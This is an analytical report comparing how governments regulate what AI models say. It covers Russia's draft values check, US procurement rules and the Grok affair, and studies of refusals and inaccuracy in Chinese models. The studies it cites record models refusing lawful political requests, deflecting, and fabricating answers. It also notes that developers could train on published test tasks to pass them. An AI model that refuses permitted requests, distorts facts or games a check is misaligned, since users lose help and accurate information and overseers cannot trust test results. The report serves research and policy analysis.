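TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России* (2026) reports that, under the draft rules for the values check, the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, would examine the models at the federal budget's expense. Developers would have to disclose the architecture and the number of parameters, prove that their servers are in Russia, and give the laboratory unlimited access to the model's API, the interface through which other programs send it questions. The institute would compare the model's answers with reference data, partly using other AI models as graders. The ministry hopes to start on March 1, 2027.

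The draft could still change, but several of its features would affect what developers do.

An API test covers the whole service, including any system prompt or filter, so a developer could pass by adding a filter to a model whose weights it had hardly changed. By contrast, the Chinese pass mark applies to the model's raw output. If the Russian draft is adopted in this form and the institute does not ask for unfiltered access, more of Russia's restrictions may be in the software around the model, which open releases leave out.

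Reference answers are stricter than a list of forbidden content. A Chinese model can pass most of its test by avoiding 31 risks, but a model graded against reference answers has to say roughly what they say. If Tellmar's government used such a test for the dock shooting, and its reference answer called the event a riot, a model that refused to answer might score badly, while one that substituted the government's account would score well. The reference answers could also be sensible, and they probably will be for many of the 17 values, such as mercy.

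The test tasks would also become public and be updated no more than once a year. Publication would let outsiders see what the state wants models to say, but it would weaken the test, because a developer could train its model on the published tasks and pass without changing how it answers anything else. Chinese developers are expected to update their question banks every month, though they write the questions themselves.

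I expect the other half of the check, conformity with Russian law, to matter more than the values. Since March 2022, spreading "false information" about the armed forces has been a crime in Russia, and a court sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years in prison for speaking about the killings of civilians in Bucha. A model that described those killings accurately could fail the check on legal grounds alone.

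An expert quoted in BFM.ru's *Эксперт о новых правилах развития ИИ в РФ* (2026) expects the bureaucracy to slow the development of Russian models. Developers often retrain models several times a year, and a check of one version is poor evidence about the next. A model with a status could easily fall behind its competitors if every update needs a new examination, but without new examinations the results will soon apply only to a version that nobody uses.

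### Chinese weights in Russian models

bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) describes almost all of Russia's major AI systems as based on foreign models. Kuteynikov and Popovets give the particulars. Yandex used the weights of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-32B to build YandexGPT 5 Pro. T-Bank's T-Pro and T-Lite and MTS AI's Cotype are built on successive generations of Qwen.

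Sber says it trains GigaChat from scratch, using an architecture its engineers modelled on DeepSeek's. An architecture specifies how a model's calculations are arranged. Chinese restrictions on topics such as Taiwan are stored in a model's weights, so a developer that copies only the architecture does not inherit them. It could still pick some up by training on text generated by a Chinese model.

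The law allows for models like Yandex's. Qwen-2.5-32B has an open licence, so it can be a component of a national model, though not of a sovereign one. Under the November draft, the developer of a national model must control its essential characteristics and be free to train it further, including by changing its functions and properties. The developer must therefore be able to change what the model has learned, but is not required to look for Chinese restrictions or remove them.

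One model could then carry two states' restrictions. Alibaba builds its models under the Chinese mandate, and a Russian company that retrains one on Russian material would add whatever the values check requires. The two sets of restrictions would conflict on few subjects, so the finished model might decline to discuss either the 1989 Tiananmen protests or the war in Ukraine. The Russian check would probably miss the refusal on Tiananmen, because its designers have no obvious reason to ask about the protests.

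The official Russian and Chinese positions conflict on a few subjects. In March 1969, Soviet and Chinese soldiers fought over a Ussuri River island that Russians call Damansky and Chinese call Zhenbao, and each government blamed the other. A Russian model with Chinese weights might give either government's account, perhaps depending on which name the user types.

How much of a restriction survives depends on which version of the model the Russian company started from. If it took weights that had only been pre-trained, it inherited the effects of Chinese data filtering but not of later training to decline certain requests. If it took a finished chatbot, it inherited both. Further training can also weaken or remove a restriction, as independent groups have shown with DeepSeek-R1.

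There is no well-known test of whether Chinese restrictions persist in YandexGPT, T-Pro or Cotype. A Russian study that Герцен (2026) describes in *Российские ученые изучили культурный код ИИ* comes fairly close. It found that models absorb the cultural values of the people who train them, particularly during post-training, and that GigaChat and YandexGPT reproduce the Russian context more accurately. The language of the question also affected the answer more than the choice of model did. These findings suggest that Russian post-training can strongly affect a model with Chinese weights. However, they are about culture, and a model can reproduce Russian culture accurately while still refusing to discuss Tiananmen.

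The missing experiment would not be expensive, because T-Bank publishes T-Pro's weights. A researcher could run T-Pro without its serving filters, ask it about subjects that China restricts, and put the same questions to GigaChat and the Qwen model T-Pro came from. If T-Pro and Qwen avoided the same questions while GigaChat answered them, T-Pro would probably have inherited the restriction from Qwen. Given the study's result on language, the researcher should ask every question in Russian, Chinese and English.

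The same question arises outside Russia, for example with the Arabic model that MiniMax built for Humain.

### Other national programmes

Most countries with a national model programme have no check like China's or Russia's. Vietnam, Kazakhstan, India, South Korea and Switzerland each have a document that bears on what a model may say, but these documents differ a lot in how specific and binding they are.

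**Vietnam** comes closest to a state value mandate. Its AI law, passed in December 2025 and in effect since March 2026, includes respect for ethical standards and Vietnamese cultural values among its general principles. The law requires an assessment of high-risk AI systems, but it does not set up a test of whether a chatbot's answers fit those values. Vietnamese law separately bans online propaganda against the state. That ban applies to any speaker, not specifically to models, but a company that runs a chatbot in Vietnam has good reason to treat it like a mandate for models.

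**Kazakhstan** regulates AI output without a list of values. Its AI law, signed in November 2025, bans systems that manipulate people or score them socially. It also bans systems that create or spread output that Kazakh law already forbids, which brings existing limits on speech into AI law. A September 2025 text of the bill, *Об искусственном интеллекте* (Mazhilis, 2025), defines AI in almost the same words as the Russian law, as the imitation of human cognitive functions with results comparable to a person's or better. Unlike Russia, Kazakhstan has no conformity check against national values. Researchers at Nazarbayev University built the country's KazLLM on Meta's American Llama models.

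**India** has an advisory, which is weaker than a law. In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and it answered that some experts had described certain of his policies that way. A minister said the answer broke Indian rules. On March 1, the IT ministry told platforms to get government permission before offering under-tested models to the public. Two weeks later, after industry complaints, it dropped that requirement.

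Under the revised advisory, platforms should still ensure that their models do not permit bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of elections. Whether companies must obey it is disputed. If they must, it is a state value mandate, though a vague one, and the Gemini affair shows how an official might use it. One provision concerns truthfulness. Platforms should label unreliable models as possibly fallible, which warns users but sets no requirements for the models' answers. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 recommend relying on existing law and voluntary measures rather than a new statute.

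**South Korea** has no value mandate. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users when a service uses generative AI and to label the AI's output. The government can publish ethical principles, but companies don't have to follow them.

The Korean contest for the best home-grown model shows that a state can be very strict about a model's independence without taking an official position on its answers. In January 2026 the organisers eliminated Naver Cloud, one of the favourites, because the image-processing part of its model used weights from Qwen. The Russian law would allow an open-licence component like that in a national model but would require the model to pass a values check, which Korea does not.

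**Switzerland** has no value mandate either. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released the model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025 and published its weights, training data and methods. They also wrote a "Swiss AI Charter" to guide the model's answers to contested questions. The charter draws on Swiss traditions such as consensus-building and multilingualism, and calls for accurate answers based on sound knowledge.

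The charter is a borderline case of a mandate. Public institutions wrote it and public money paid for the model, but no statute or contract requires models offered in Switzerland to follow its values, so a private Swiss company can ignore it. It is therefore more like Anthropic's constitution for Claude than the Chinese measures. The developers also published it, so a user who dislikes an answer can look up the principle behind it.

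### The rules compared

The table is current as of early December 2026. "None" under accuracy means the rules set no general requirement that a chatbot's answers be correct, though other laws, such as those on defamation or medical products, may still apply.

| Country | Main text | Who is covered | Values named | Test of values | Penalty or benefit | Duty of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
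| China | *Interim Measures* (2023) and the 2025 national standard | Services for the public in mainland China | Core Socialist Values | Developer's own question banks, with a 90% pass mark | Correction orders, suspension, penalties under other laws | Take steps to improve accuracy, with no minimum score |
| Russia | Law No. 243-FZ (2026), with test rules in draft | Developers seeking a status for a model of at least a billion parameters | Traditional Russian spiritual and moral values | Planned for March 2027 at a state institute, using reference answers | Copyright exception, state data, support and possibly reserved markets; no specific penalties yet | None |
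| Vietnam | AI law (2025) | Organisations and people that develop, supply or use AI | Vietnamese cultural values, as a general principle | None | Administrative and criminal penalties under other rules | None |
| Kazakhstan | AI law (2025) | Owners and users of AI systems | None, but it bans output that other laws forbid | None | Administrative fines | None |
| India | IT ministry advisory (March 2024), of disputed force | Online platforms | No national values, but it opposes bias, discrimination and threats to elections | None | Possible liability under IT law | Label unreliable models |
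| South Korea | AI Basic Act (in force 2026) | Companies offering AI in South Korea | None | None | Fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for failing to notify users | None |
| Switzerland | No binding text on values; Apertus has a charter | Apertus only | None in law | None in law | None | None in law, but the charter calls for accuracy |

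## Is the United States' demand for truth-seeking and neutral models also a value mandate?

The United States sets conditions only on the models its government buys. It does not require chatbots to be approved, as China does, or check their values, as Russia does. Its conditions call for truth and political neutrality, and they are a state value mandate because neutrality is a value. The mandate is narrow, though, and the wording that reaches vendors has become much weaker since 2025.

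### The order of July 2025

*Executive Order 14319* (Trump, 2025) defined the two conditions for federal purchases, called the "Unbiased AI Principles". Under the truth-seeking principle, a model must be truthful when a user asks for facts or analysis. It must also prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

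Under the neutrality principle, models must be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate their answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion, a common name for programmes meant to help under-represented groups. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user prompts or can readily see those judgments.

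That exception is broad. The order told the White House budget office to let vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. Read literally, this would let a developer sell the government a model with openly libertarian instructions if the people using it could read them, although under the same principle the model is still supposed to be "nonpartisan".

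The order covers only federal purchases. It allows exceptions for national security systems and gives nobody a right to sue the government under it, for example over a federal chatbot they think is biased.

The opening section explains what the president had in mind through three examples of failures: a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures, a model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people, and a model that would not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. It also lists ideas it treats as part of DEI, including critical race theory, "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". The list has no legal force of its own, but an official who has to decide what counts as dogma would naturally look there.

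### What the budget office asks vendors to disclose

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget 120 days, until November 20, 2025, to write guidance. The office issued its memorandum, M-26-04, three weeks late, on December 11. The memorandum repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI".

Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

- an acceptable use policy
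- a model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer trained and tested the product
- tutorials or similar help for users
- a way for users to complain about answers that violate the principles, for which an email inbox is enough

Most large developers publish the first three anyway.

An agency that wants more assurance, perhaps because the public will use the chatbot, can request the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests, besides the details of system prompts, filters and foreign training already mentioned. One method uses pairs of prompts on political topics, such as the same request about a Republican senator and a Democratic one. The agency can also ask for benchmark scores on honesty and accuracy, and for details of any changes a reseller made to the developer's model. It should avoid demanding the model's weights if possible.

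M-26-04 has no question bank, pass mark or reference answers, so each agency reads the vendor's documents and decides for itself. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that vendors therefore evaluate themselves, and that complaints about bad answers mostly go to the company that produced them. The first objection is sound, but the second is slightly unfair, since the memorandum also directs agencies to create a process for their own staff to report violations.

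The memorandum has other gaps. It does not apply to national security systems, although it encourages agencies to follow it there. Agencies that take a model under a free open-source licence need only do "due diligence" on it. Agencies should amend existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office renews it.

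### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies use, so its standard wording reaches many vendors. In 2026 it published two drafts and then a final version of a clause on language models.

| Text | What the vendor must do | Ideology named | Vendor's liability for the cost of removing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
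| Executive order, July 2025 | Supply a model that complies with both principles | DEI | Decommissioning costs |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance | Diversity, equity, inclusion | Reasonable decommissioning costs |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | Ensure compliance | None | Reasonable costs, up to a cap set for each contract |
| GSA clause, October 2026 | Make "reasonable efforts" at factual and objective answers | None | At most 25% of the affected order |

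The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was in some ways stricter than the president's order. It would have banned ideological judgments without the order's exception for those that users prompt or can see. It would also have barred models from refusing requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies, although vendors would not have had to retrain their models to comply. The draft would thus have penalised certain refusals, whereas Chinese developers must show that their models refuse enough.

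The government could also test the model at any time for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", using benchmarks it did not have to disclose. Secret tests are harder to train for than the public tasks that Russia plans, but a vendor can't correct a model to meet a standard it hasn't seen. The law firm Baker Botts pointed out that the draft gave no standard for telling ideological content from a legitimate safety measure. If a company tests whether its model treats ethnic groups differently, as state laws increasingly require, officials might regard the testing itself as ideological.

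GSA published its revision on June 17. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, found that only the neutrality provisions had become stricter. The revision dropped the reference to diversity and the ban on policy-based refusals, but it required vendors to "ensure" compliance rather than just make commercial efforts. GSA would have to reveal its benchmarks only if it cited bias as grounds for acting against a vendor. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) quotes the draft's list of ways a vendor might embed a judgment, which covers most of what a developer does to a model, from selecting training data to fine-tuning and system prompts.

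Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that a trade group, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, objected that contractors who operate somebody else's model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause no longer includes the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" or most mentions of the unbiased AI principles. A vendor must instead use "reasonable efforts" to build and configure a model that responds to factual questions, puts accuracy and objectivity first and acknowledges uncertainty. The CAC similarly relaxed its accuracy requirement in 2023,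 but it kept its political requirements at full strength, while GSA relaxed its demands for both neutrality and truth.

Some of the older approach survives. The government keeps its right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses. It can now suspend a model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem. Vendors must also report within seven days any material change that makes a model's output materially more biased. Will (2026) points out in *‘Hallelujah’* that vendors must still supply, on request, documents and testing methods tied to the unbiased AI principles, even though the clause no longer lists them.

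The clause covers purchases where a language model is a material feature of the product, and generally excludes tools that a contractor uses only internally. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) adds that GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its own regulations that can take effect before formal rulemaking. The wording could therefore change again.

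GSA also can't repeal a presidential order, so every agency must still require compliance with both principles in its new contracts for language models. An agency that relies on the weaker GSA clause may need to add its own terms.

The Pentagon wrote such terms the day after the GSA clause took effect. In an October 20 memorandum, its head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, told acquisition leaders that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates: a form on which the office that needs the model selects the disclosures it wants, standard instructions to vendors on what to submit, and contract language. Each part of the department can adapt them to the purchase and its risks. The Pentagon was distributing standard wording to enforce the "unbiased AI principles" in the same week that another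 agency had nearly stopped using the phrase.

### Has any vendor lost a contract?

No agency is publicly known to have refused or ended a contract because a model breached either principle. Hickok wrote in March 2026 that the administration had taken no such action. An agency may have refused a contract quietly, since the public can't see the results of any tests agencies run.

The clearest candidate was Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. In August 2025 a group of organisations including Public Citizen and Common Cause asked the budget office to keep Grok out of federal agencies, arguing that it was incompatible with the president's own order (Axios, 2025). Critics pointed to answers that promoted the claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa and cast doubt on the death toll of the Holocaust. Historians have established that toll, so doubting it looks like a plain breach of a duty to prioritise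 historical accuracy.

GSA then signed an agreement offering Grok to every federal agency for 42 cents each. Public Citizen (2025) sent a second letter in October. By then Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had told a Senate subcommittee that the consequences of selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". When asked about Grok and antisemitic conspiracy theories, he said such behaviour would be subject to the procurement restrictions. Public Citizen sent its *Third Letter Sent to OMB Urging the Suspension and Removal of Grok* after Grok produced sexualised images of women and apparent minors.

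On August 31, 2026, Pentagon officials announced that Grok and ChatGPT would join the department's AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

The financial penalty would have mattered little to xAI compared with losing access to federal customers. If an agency placed a new 42-cent order under the October clause, decommissioning costs would be capped at about ten cents.

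The government did order agencies to stop using Anthropic's models in early 2026, but the disagreement was over what it could do with them, not whether their answers were neutral. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* traces the order to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which reportedly insisted on using Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes".

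Officials have not publicly enforced the order against anyone, so the Grok affair does not prove that they enforce it only against their opponents, though critics could read it that way. The affair does show that a well-documented complaint about truthfulness was not enough to get a model removed.

### Is required neutrality itself a value?

The first argument for calling the order a value mandate is that DEI is the only ideology it names, describing it as an "existential threat to reliable AI." A developer that wants federal business can see which kind of bias worries officials, and has little reason to look as hard for the opposite kind.

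Officials also decide what counts as neutral. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that testing for bias was hard to object to, but that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". McSherry worried that the phrase could disguise a decision not to work with certain companies. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that the new wording on accuracy and objectivity still left some room for an administration to pressure vendors, though less than the drafts had.

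Even a better-drafted rule would have a more basic problem. Somebody has to decide which questions have two sides before a model can treat those sides equally. Evidence can settle that for the age of the Earth but not for the wrongness of slavery, and hardly anyone wants a chatbot to be neutral about slavery. Any workable rule of neutrality therefore depends on an earlier judgment about which moral questions are still open.

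Defenders of the order can reply that governments have long demanded impartiality from civil servants, and few people call that indoctrination. Impartiality may be a value, but unlike a requirement to uphold socialism or traditional families, it doesn't require any particular conclusion. The truth-seeking principle is even less like a political doctrine, since a truthful model will sometimes embarrass the government that bought it. If a port official in Tellmar bought a model on these terms and asked it about the dock shooting, the full answer would best satisfy the contract, even though it is also the answer most likely to fail the Chinese test.

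The order binds only sellers who want federal money, as its defenders can also point out. That makes it a narrow mandate, but still a mandate. A developer might decide that changing one model for all its customers is cheaper than maintaining a separate federal version, and the public would then get the government's preferences without any law requiring it.

The exception for disclosed judgments is a much better defence. Because it allows any opinion the user can see, the rule mainly prohibits hidden persuasion, and neither the Chinese nor the Russian rules have a similar exception. But its protection depends on the contract, and GSA dropped the exception from its March draft. A vendor whose model faces an official's benchmark would want the contract to include it.

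### A factual question and a value question

Suppose a federal employee asks, "Does unconscious bias make it harder for Black applicants to get jobs?" Researchers who sent employers matched applications under different names have repeatedly found that applicants with typically Black names get fewer replies. Whether the cause is unconscious is less clear, partly because the best-known test of unconscious bias only weakly predicts how individuals behave. An answer that reports both findings follows the truth-seeking principle, including its requirement to acknowledge uncertainty.

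The same answer uses the concept of unconscious bias, which the order lists under DEI. It should still pass, because the user raised the subject and the order forbids manipulating answers in favour of a dogma but does not forbid mentioning one. A flat "yes" would overstate the evidence, as would calling unconscious bias a myth. On this question, those who deny that the order is a value mandate have the better argument, because a developer only has to be accurate to comply.

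Their position is weaker if the employee asks something broader, such as "Why does our office keep turning down qualified applicants?" A good answer might include slow paperwork, badly written job descriptions and bias among interviewers. The employee did not ask about bias, so an official could label any mention of it "unsolicited ideological content". A cautious vendor might train its model to leave bias out, and the answer would then omit a possible cause for which there is evidence.

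The order itself raises a value question: would it be right to misgender somebody if that were the only way to prevent a nuclear apocalypse? Most people would say yes, but no experiment or archive can show that they are correct, so the truth-seeking principle doesn't settle the matter. A strictly neutral model would set out the considerations on each side and decline to choose, and the order's drafters would probably object to that nearly as much as to a "no". They present the model's refusal to put lives first as a self-evident failure. This relies on a very widely shared moral judgment, so here the order does favour a particular value.

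The more realistic cases are smaller. For example, an employee at the Department of Veterans Affairs might ask a model to draft a letter to a veteran whose file says "male" and who signs as "Ms Carter". The model can write "Mr", "Ms" or neither, and somebody will see a political position in each choice. If the department's own instructions specify the form of address, the user has prompted the judgment and the order allows it. If they don't, the developer could publish a rule that the model copies the signature, and the order's exception for visible judgments should cover that too. The March draft would have offered neither protection. The October clause drops the ban on such judgments, but a government benchmark could still mark "Ms" as ideological, and the vendor might find out only after an agency had suspended the model.

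## Do models built under a mandate refuse more or answer less accurately?

Most Chinese models refuse political questions about China far more often than American models do, and some also answer less accurately. The size of the difference varies widely among Chinese developers, even though they all work under the same law. It is harder to establish whether the law causes the difference. There is little evidence about Russian models and almost none about models from the Gulf states.

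### Nine models and 145 questions

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) compared four Chinese models with five American ones. The Chinese models were BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Ernie Bot from 2023, and a DeepSeek model from early 2025. The American models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 2 from 2023, and GPT-4o, which they tested in 2025. Developers have released several generations of models since then, so the results mainly show how early Chinese chatbots behaved.

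Pan and Xu wrote the 145 questions in June 2023, all in the form "Please tell me about ...". They took the subjects from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. The subjects range from the Tiananmen protests to a 2013 protest in a single village in Xiamen. Each model received every question once in each of 100 conversations, in random order.

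To count refusals, annotators picked out the phrases that models use to decline, and a keyword search then counted answers of up to 100 characters that contained them. This method misses long refusals and any deflection that avoids the stock phrases. An answer was "completely inaccurate" if it failed to convey the key components of the correct one. For example, a correct answer about Gao Yu had to state that she is a journalist and was arrested.

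The table gives the results for questions in Chinese. The last column is the number of inaccurate answers divided by the number of questions the model did not refuse.

| Model | Year | Refused | Completely inaccurate | Inaccurate among questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60.2% | 8.3% | 21% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36.5% | 22.6% | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 31.7% | 17.7% | 26% |
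| ChatGLM | 2023 | 9.9% | 8.6% | 10% |
| Llama 2 (uncensored) | 2023 | 2.8% | Not compared | Not compared |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.4% | 10.0% | 10% |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 1.3% | Not compared | Not compared |
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | 0% | 6.2% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 0% | 8.0% | 8% |

The gap in refusals is very large, but the gap in accuracy is less consistent. Only Ernie Bot and DeepSeek were significantly less accurate than GPT-3.5, and BaiChuan's inaccuracy rate of 8.3 percent was slightly lower than GPT-4's 10 percent. However, BaiChuan refused three in five questions, and refusals don't count as inaccurate answers. When it did answer, it was completely wrong about a fifth of the time. Pan and Xu left the Llama models out of the accuracy comparison because those models sometimes replied in English, and translating the replies could have introduced errors.

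DeepSeek refused to answer about 36% of these questions and gave completely inaccurate answers to about 23%. Its answers to the other 41% conveyed the key facts, though they could still have been slanted. GPT-4o refused none and gave completely inaccurate answers to 8%.

Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, but the difference depends on one American model, GPT-4o. Excluding refusals, GPT-4o averaged 965 characters, ChatGLM 447, DeepSeek 425 and GPT-4 382. Without GPT-4o, the averages for the Chinese and American models are almost the same.

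Pan and Xu sort the inaccurate answers into refutation, avoidance and fabrication. In a refutation, the model disputes the question. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one model replied that no official information in China described Wei that way, and added that China is a country ruled by law. In avoidance, the model leaves out key information. A model asked about internet censorship did not mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and said that the government manages the internet lawfully to create a "clean space". In a fabrication, the model makes up information. One model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

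Some of these failures probably reflect only gaps in the models' knowledge. The American models were not under a Chinese mandate and still failed on 6 to 10 percent of the questions, several of which concern local protests that few people outside the area have heard of.

The study may also understate what ordinary users experience. Pan and Xu used each model's API, which can bypass restrictions in the consumer app. When they tried the apps by hand, they also saw whole conversations shut down and deleted. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, which tested three Chinese chatbots through ordinary user accounts, also describes real-time censorship. Some refusals are hard to explain. DeepSeek would not give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

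### Three checks on the cause

A model's country of origin can affect its answers in ways other than through law. A Chinese developer trains on more text from the Chinese internet, where censors have deleted accounts of protests for decades. Its customers may want different things from a chatbot, and it may have less money, computing power or expertise. Any of these differences could make a model do badly on a question about a village protest. Pan and Xu say their study does not establish that regulation causes the gap, but they ran three checks on the other explanations.

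Pan and Xu first compared questions in Chinese with the same questions in English. The Chinese models refused less in English, but the change was small compared with the gap between Chinese and American models. Censored Chinese text is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. If it were, the Chinese models should have done much better in English, where uncensored accounts are plentiful. Training data could still matter in other ways, since a developer can filter its English text too, and what a model learns in one language affects its answers in another. The comparison covers only three Chinese models because Pan and Xu did not test Ernie Bot in English.

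The translations used in this check also don't always match. One Chinese question asks about the "June Fourth incident", while Pan and Xu's English version asks about the Tiananmen Square "protests and massacre". Another uses the official Chinese name for the famine of 1959 to 1961, the "three years of difficulty", which becomes "the Great Chinese Famine" in English. If the blunter English wording caused extra refusals, the true difference between the languages is larger than the measured one, and training data accounts for more of the refusals.

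The second check uses 30 of the 145 questions, on subjects that the Chinese government lets people discuss in some form, such as Xi Jinping, the social credit system and Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Pan and Xu chose these questions by their own judgement, then confirmed that Baidu, a censored search engine, returned information about them. The gap in refusals was much smaller on these questions. Answer length followed a similar pattern. DeepSeek's answers averaged 602 characters on the 30 milder questions and 425 on the full set, while GPT-4's averaged 413 and 382.

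This is good evidence against general overcaution or poor engineering, either of which should have affected the milder questions too. It is weaker evidence against gaps in the training data, because censored text contains the least about the subjects censors care about. A model trained on text that left out a protest would do well on the 30 questions and badly on the rest. But gaps in the data should mostly lead to wrong answers or an admission that the model doesn't know. BaiChuan mostly declined to answer, which requires a developer to train the model to refuse or add a filter.

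The last check compares models released before and after the *Interim Measures* took effect on August 15, 2023. The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before that date and refused far less than the three Chinese models that came out afterwards, while the American models changed little over the same period. This is what we would expect if the rules caused the refusals, but the study includes only one Chinese model from before the rules. ChatGLM also has academic origins, which could explain why it refused less. Its developers already faced political constraints, because the regulator had published a stricter draft of the rules in April 2023 and older censorship law applied to Chinese internet companies. ChatGLM's refusal rate of 10 percent was well above that of any American model.

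### Changing one detail of a request

Liu and colleagues avoid some of these problems by comparing each model with itself. In September 2026 they reported tests of four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), four American models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), and two small open-weight models, one from each country.

They began with an ordinary comparison by origin, which turned out to be fragile. It used 58 requests for help with authoritarian abuses, such as rigging an election, and 58 non-political harmful requests of similar severity. A refusal is usually the right response to both kinds. Chinese models refused 88.8 percent of the political requests and American models 64.7 percent. For the non-political requests the figures were 100 and 94.3 percent. The gap between the countries was therefore 18.4 points larger for politics:

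(88.8 − 64.7) − (100 − 94.3) = 18.4

About a quarter of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four produce a gap of at least 18.4 points (p = 0.243). The result also depends on which American models are included. The gap nearly disappears (−0.9 points) when the American group contains only GPT-5.5 and Claude, without GPT-4o and Gemini. Gemini refused 20.7 percent of the political requests and GPT-5.5 refused 89.7 percent, a larger difference than the one between the two national groups.

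The main experiment used lawful, peaceful requests from an imaginary citizen, such as one for help organising a petition about tax reform. Liu and colleagues wrote three versions of each request, identical except for the names of the places and the government. One version might be set in Suzhou and Chongqing, one in Toronto and Vancouver, and one in the invented towns of Pinehill and Lakeside. They also varied whether the citizen supported or opposed the policy, and whether he or she wanted to organise other people or only write something alone. With 18 policies, this made 216 political requests.

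| Model | Refused, set in China | Refused, set abroad | Effect of China, in points | Effect of organising others, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | +79 | −2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | +74 | +19 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | +58 | +42 |
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% | +38 | +49 |
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | +62 | +27 |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | +23 | +15 |

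These figures are for requests in English. Chinese models refused 28.5 percent of the requests set in invented towns, close to the figure for foreign cities, so they were reacting to China and not to place names in general. Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but refused when the cities were Chinese and recommended official channels.

Asking for help with organising others raised refusals by 27 points, compared with 15 for opposing the government. Even when citizens wanted to organise people *in favour* of a government policy, the models refused 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 23.6 percent when they only wanted to write in favour of it. Research on Chinese social media has found a similar pattern, in which censors tolerate much criticism but remove posts that could bring people together. The models were less tolerant of criticism than those censors, refusing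 42 percent of requests that criticised the government and involved no organising.

The models varied a lot around these averages. DeepSeek refused nearly everything about China whether or not it involved organising, so the result on collective action comes from the other three models. It is also unclear whether the models are more likely to refuse requests about political organising in particular. Organising raised refusals by 8 points for apolitical community activities, about 19 points less than for political ones. That difference is statistically significant if we treat the topics as the sample, but not if we account for having only four models (p = 0.26).

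Liu and colleagues tested whether the models had simply failed to tell criticism from mobilisation by asking them, in Chinese, to classify the same requests instead of carrying them out. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled 95.2 percent of the non-organising requests as non-mobilising, so they can make the distinction. Doubao declined to classify requests involving political organising in China 61 of 72 times, but declined only once on all the other political requests.

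The results depended partly on the language of the request. When Liu and colleagues ran the experiment in Chinese, the effect of organising stayed close to 30 points, but the effect of setting the request in China fell from 62 points to about 18, partly because the models deflected instead of refusing. About 23 percent of their answers in Chinese were evasive or heavily qualified, compared with 2 percent in English. Counting those answers as failures to help raises the China effect to 32 points. An audit that uses one language and counts only refusals can therefore badly overstate or understate how restricted a model is.

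This design rules out more explanations than Pan and Xu's checks do. A generally cautious model would refuse the Toronto petition as well, and a badly built one would struggle with both. The design still cannot separate the law's effect from that of training data, because the Chinese internet has far more censored material about protest in Chongqing than about protest in Toronto. The American models also refused 23 percent of the requests about China and none about other countries, though no Chinese regulator approves them for sale. These refusals may be intended to protect users who could be arrested for organising a protest, or the models may have picked up the pattern from their training text. Whatever the reason, it could affect Chinese models too. Subtracting the American effect from the Chinese one leaves about 39 points, which is a fairer estimate than 62 of what is specific to Chinese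 models, though it does not isolate the law's effect.

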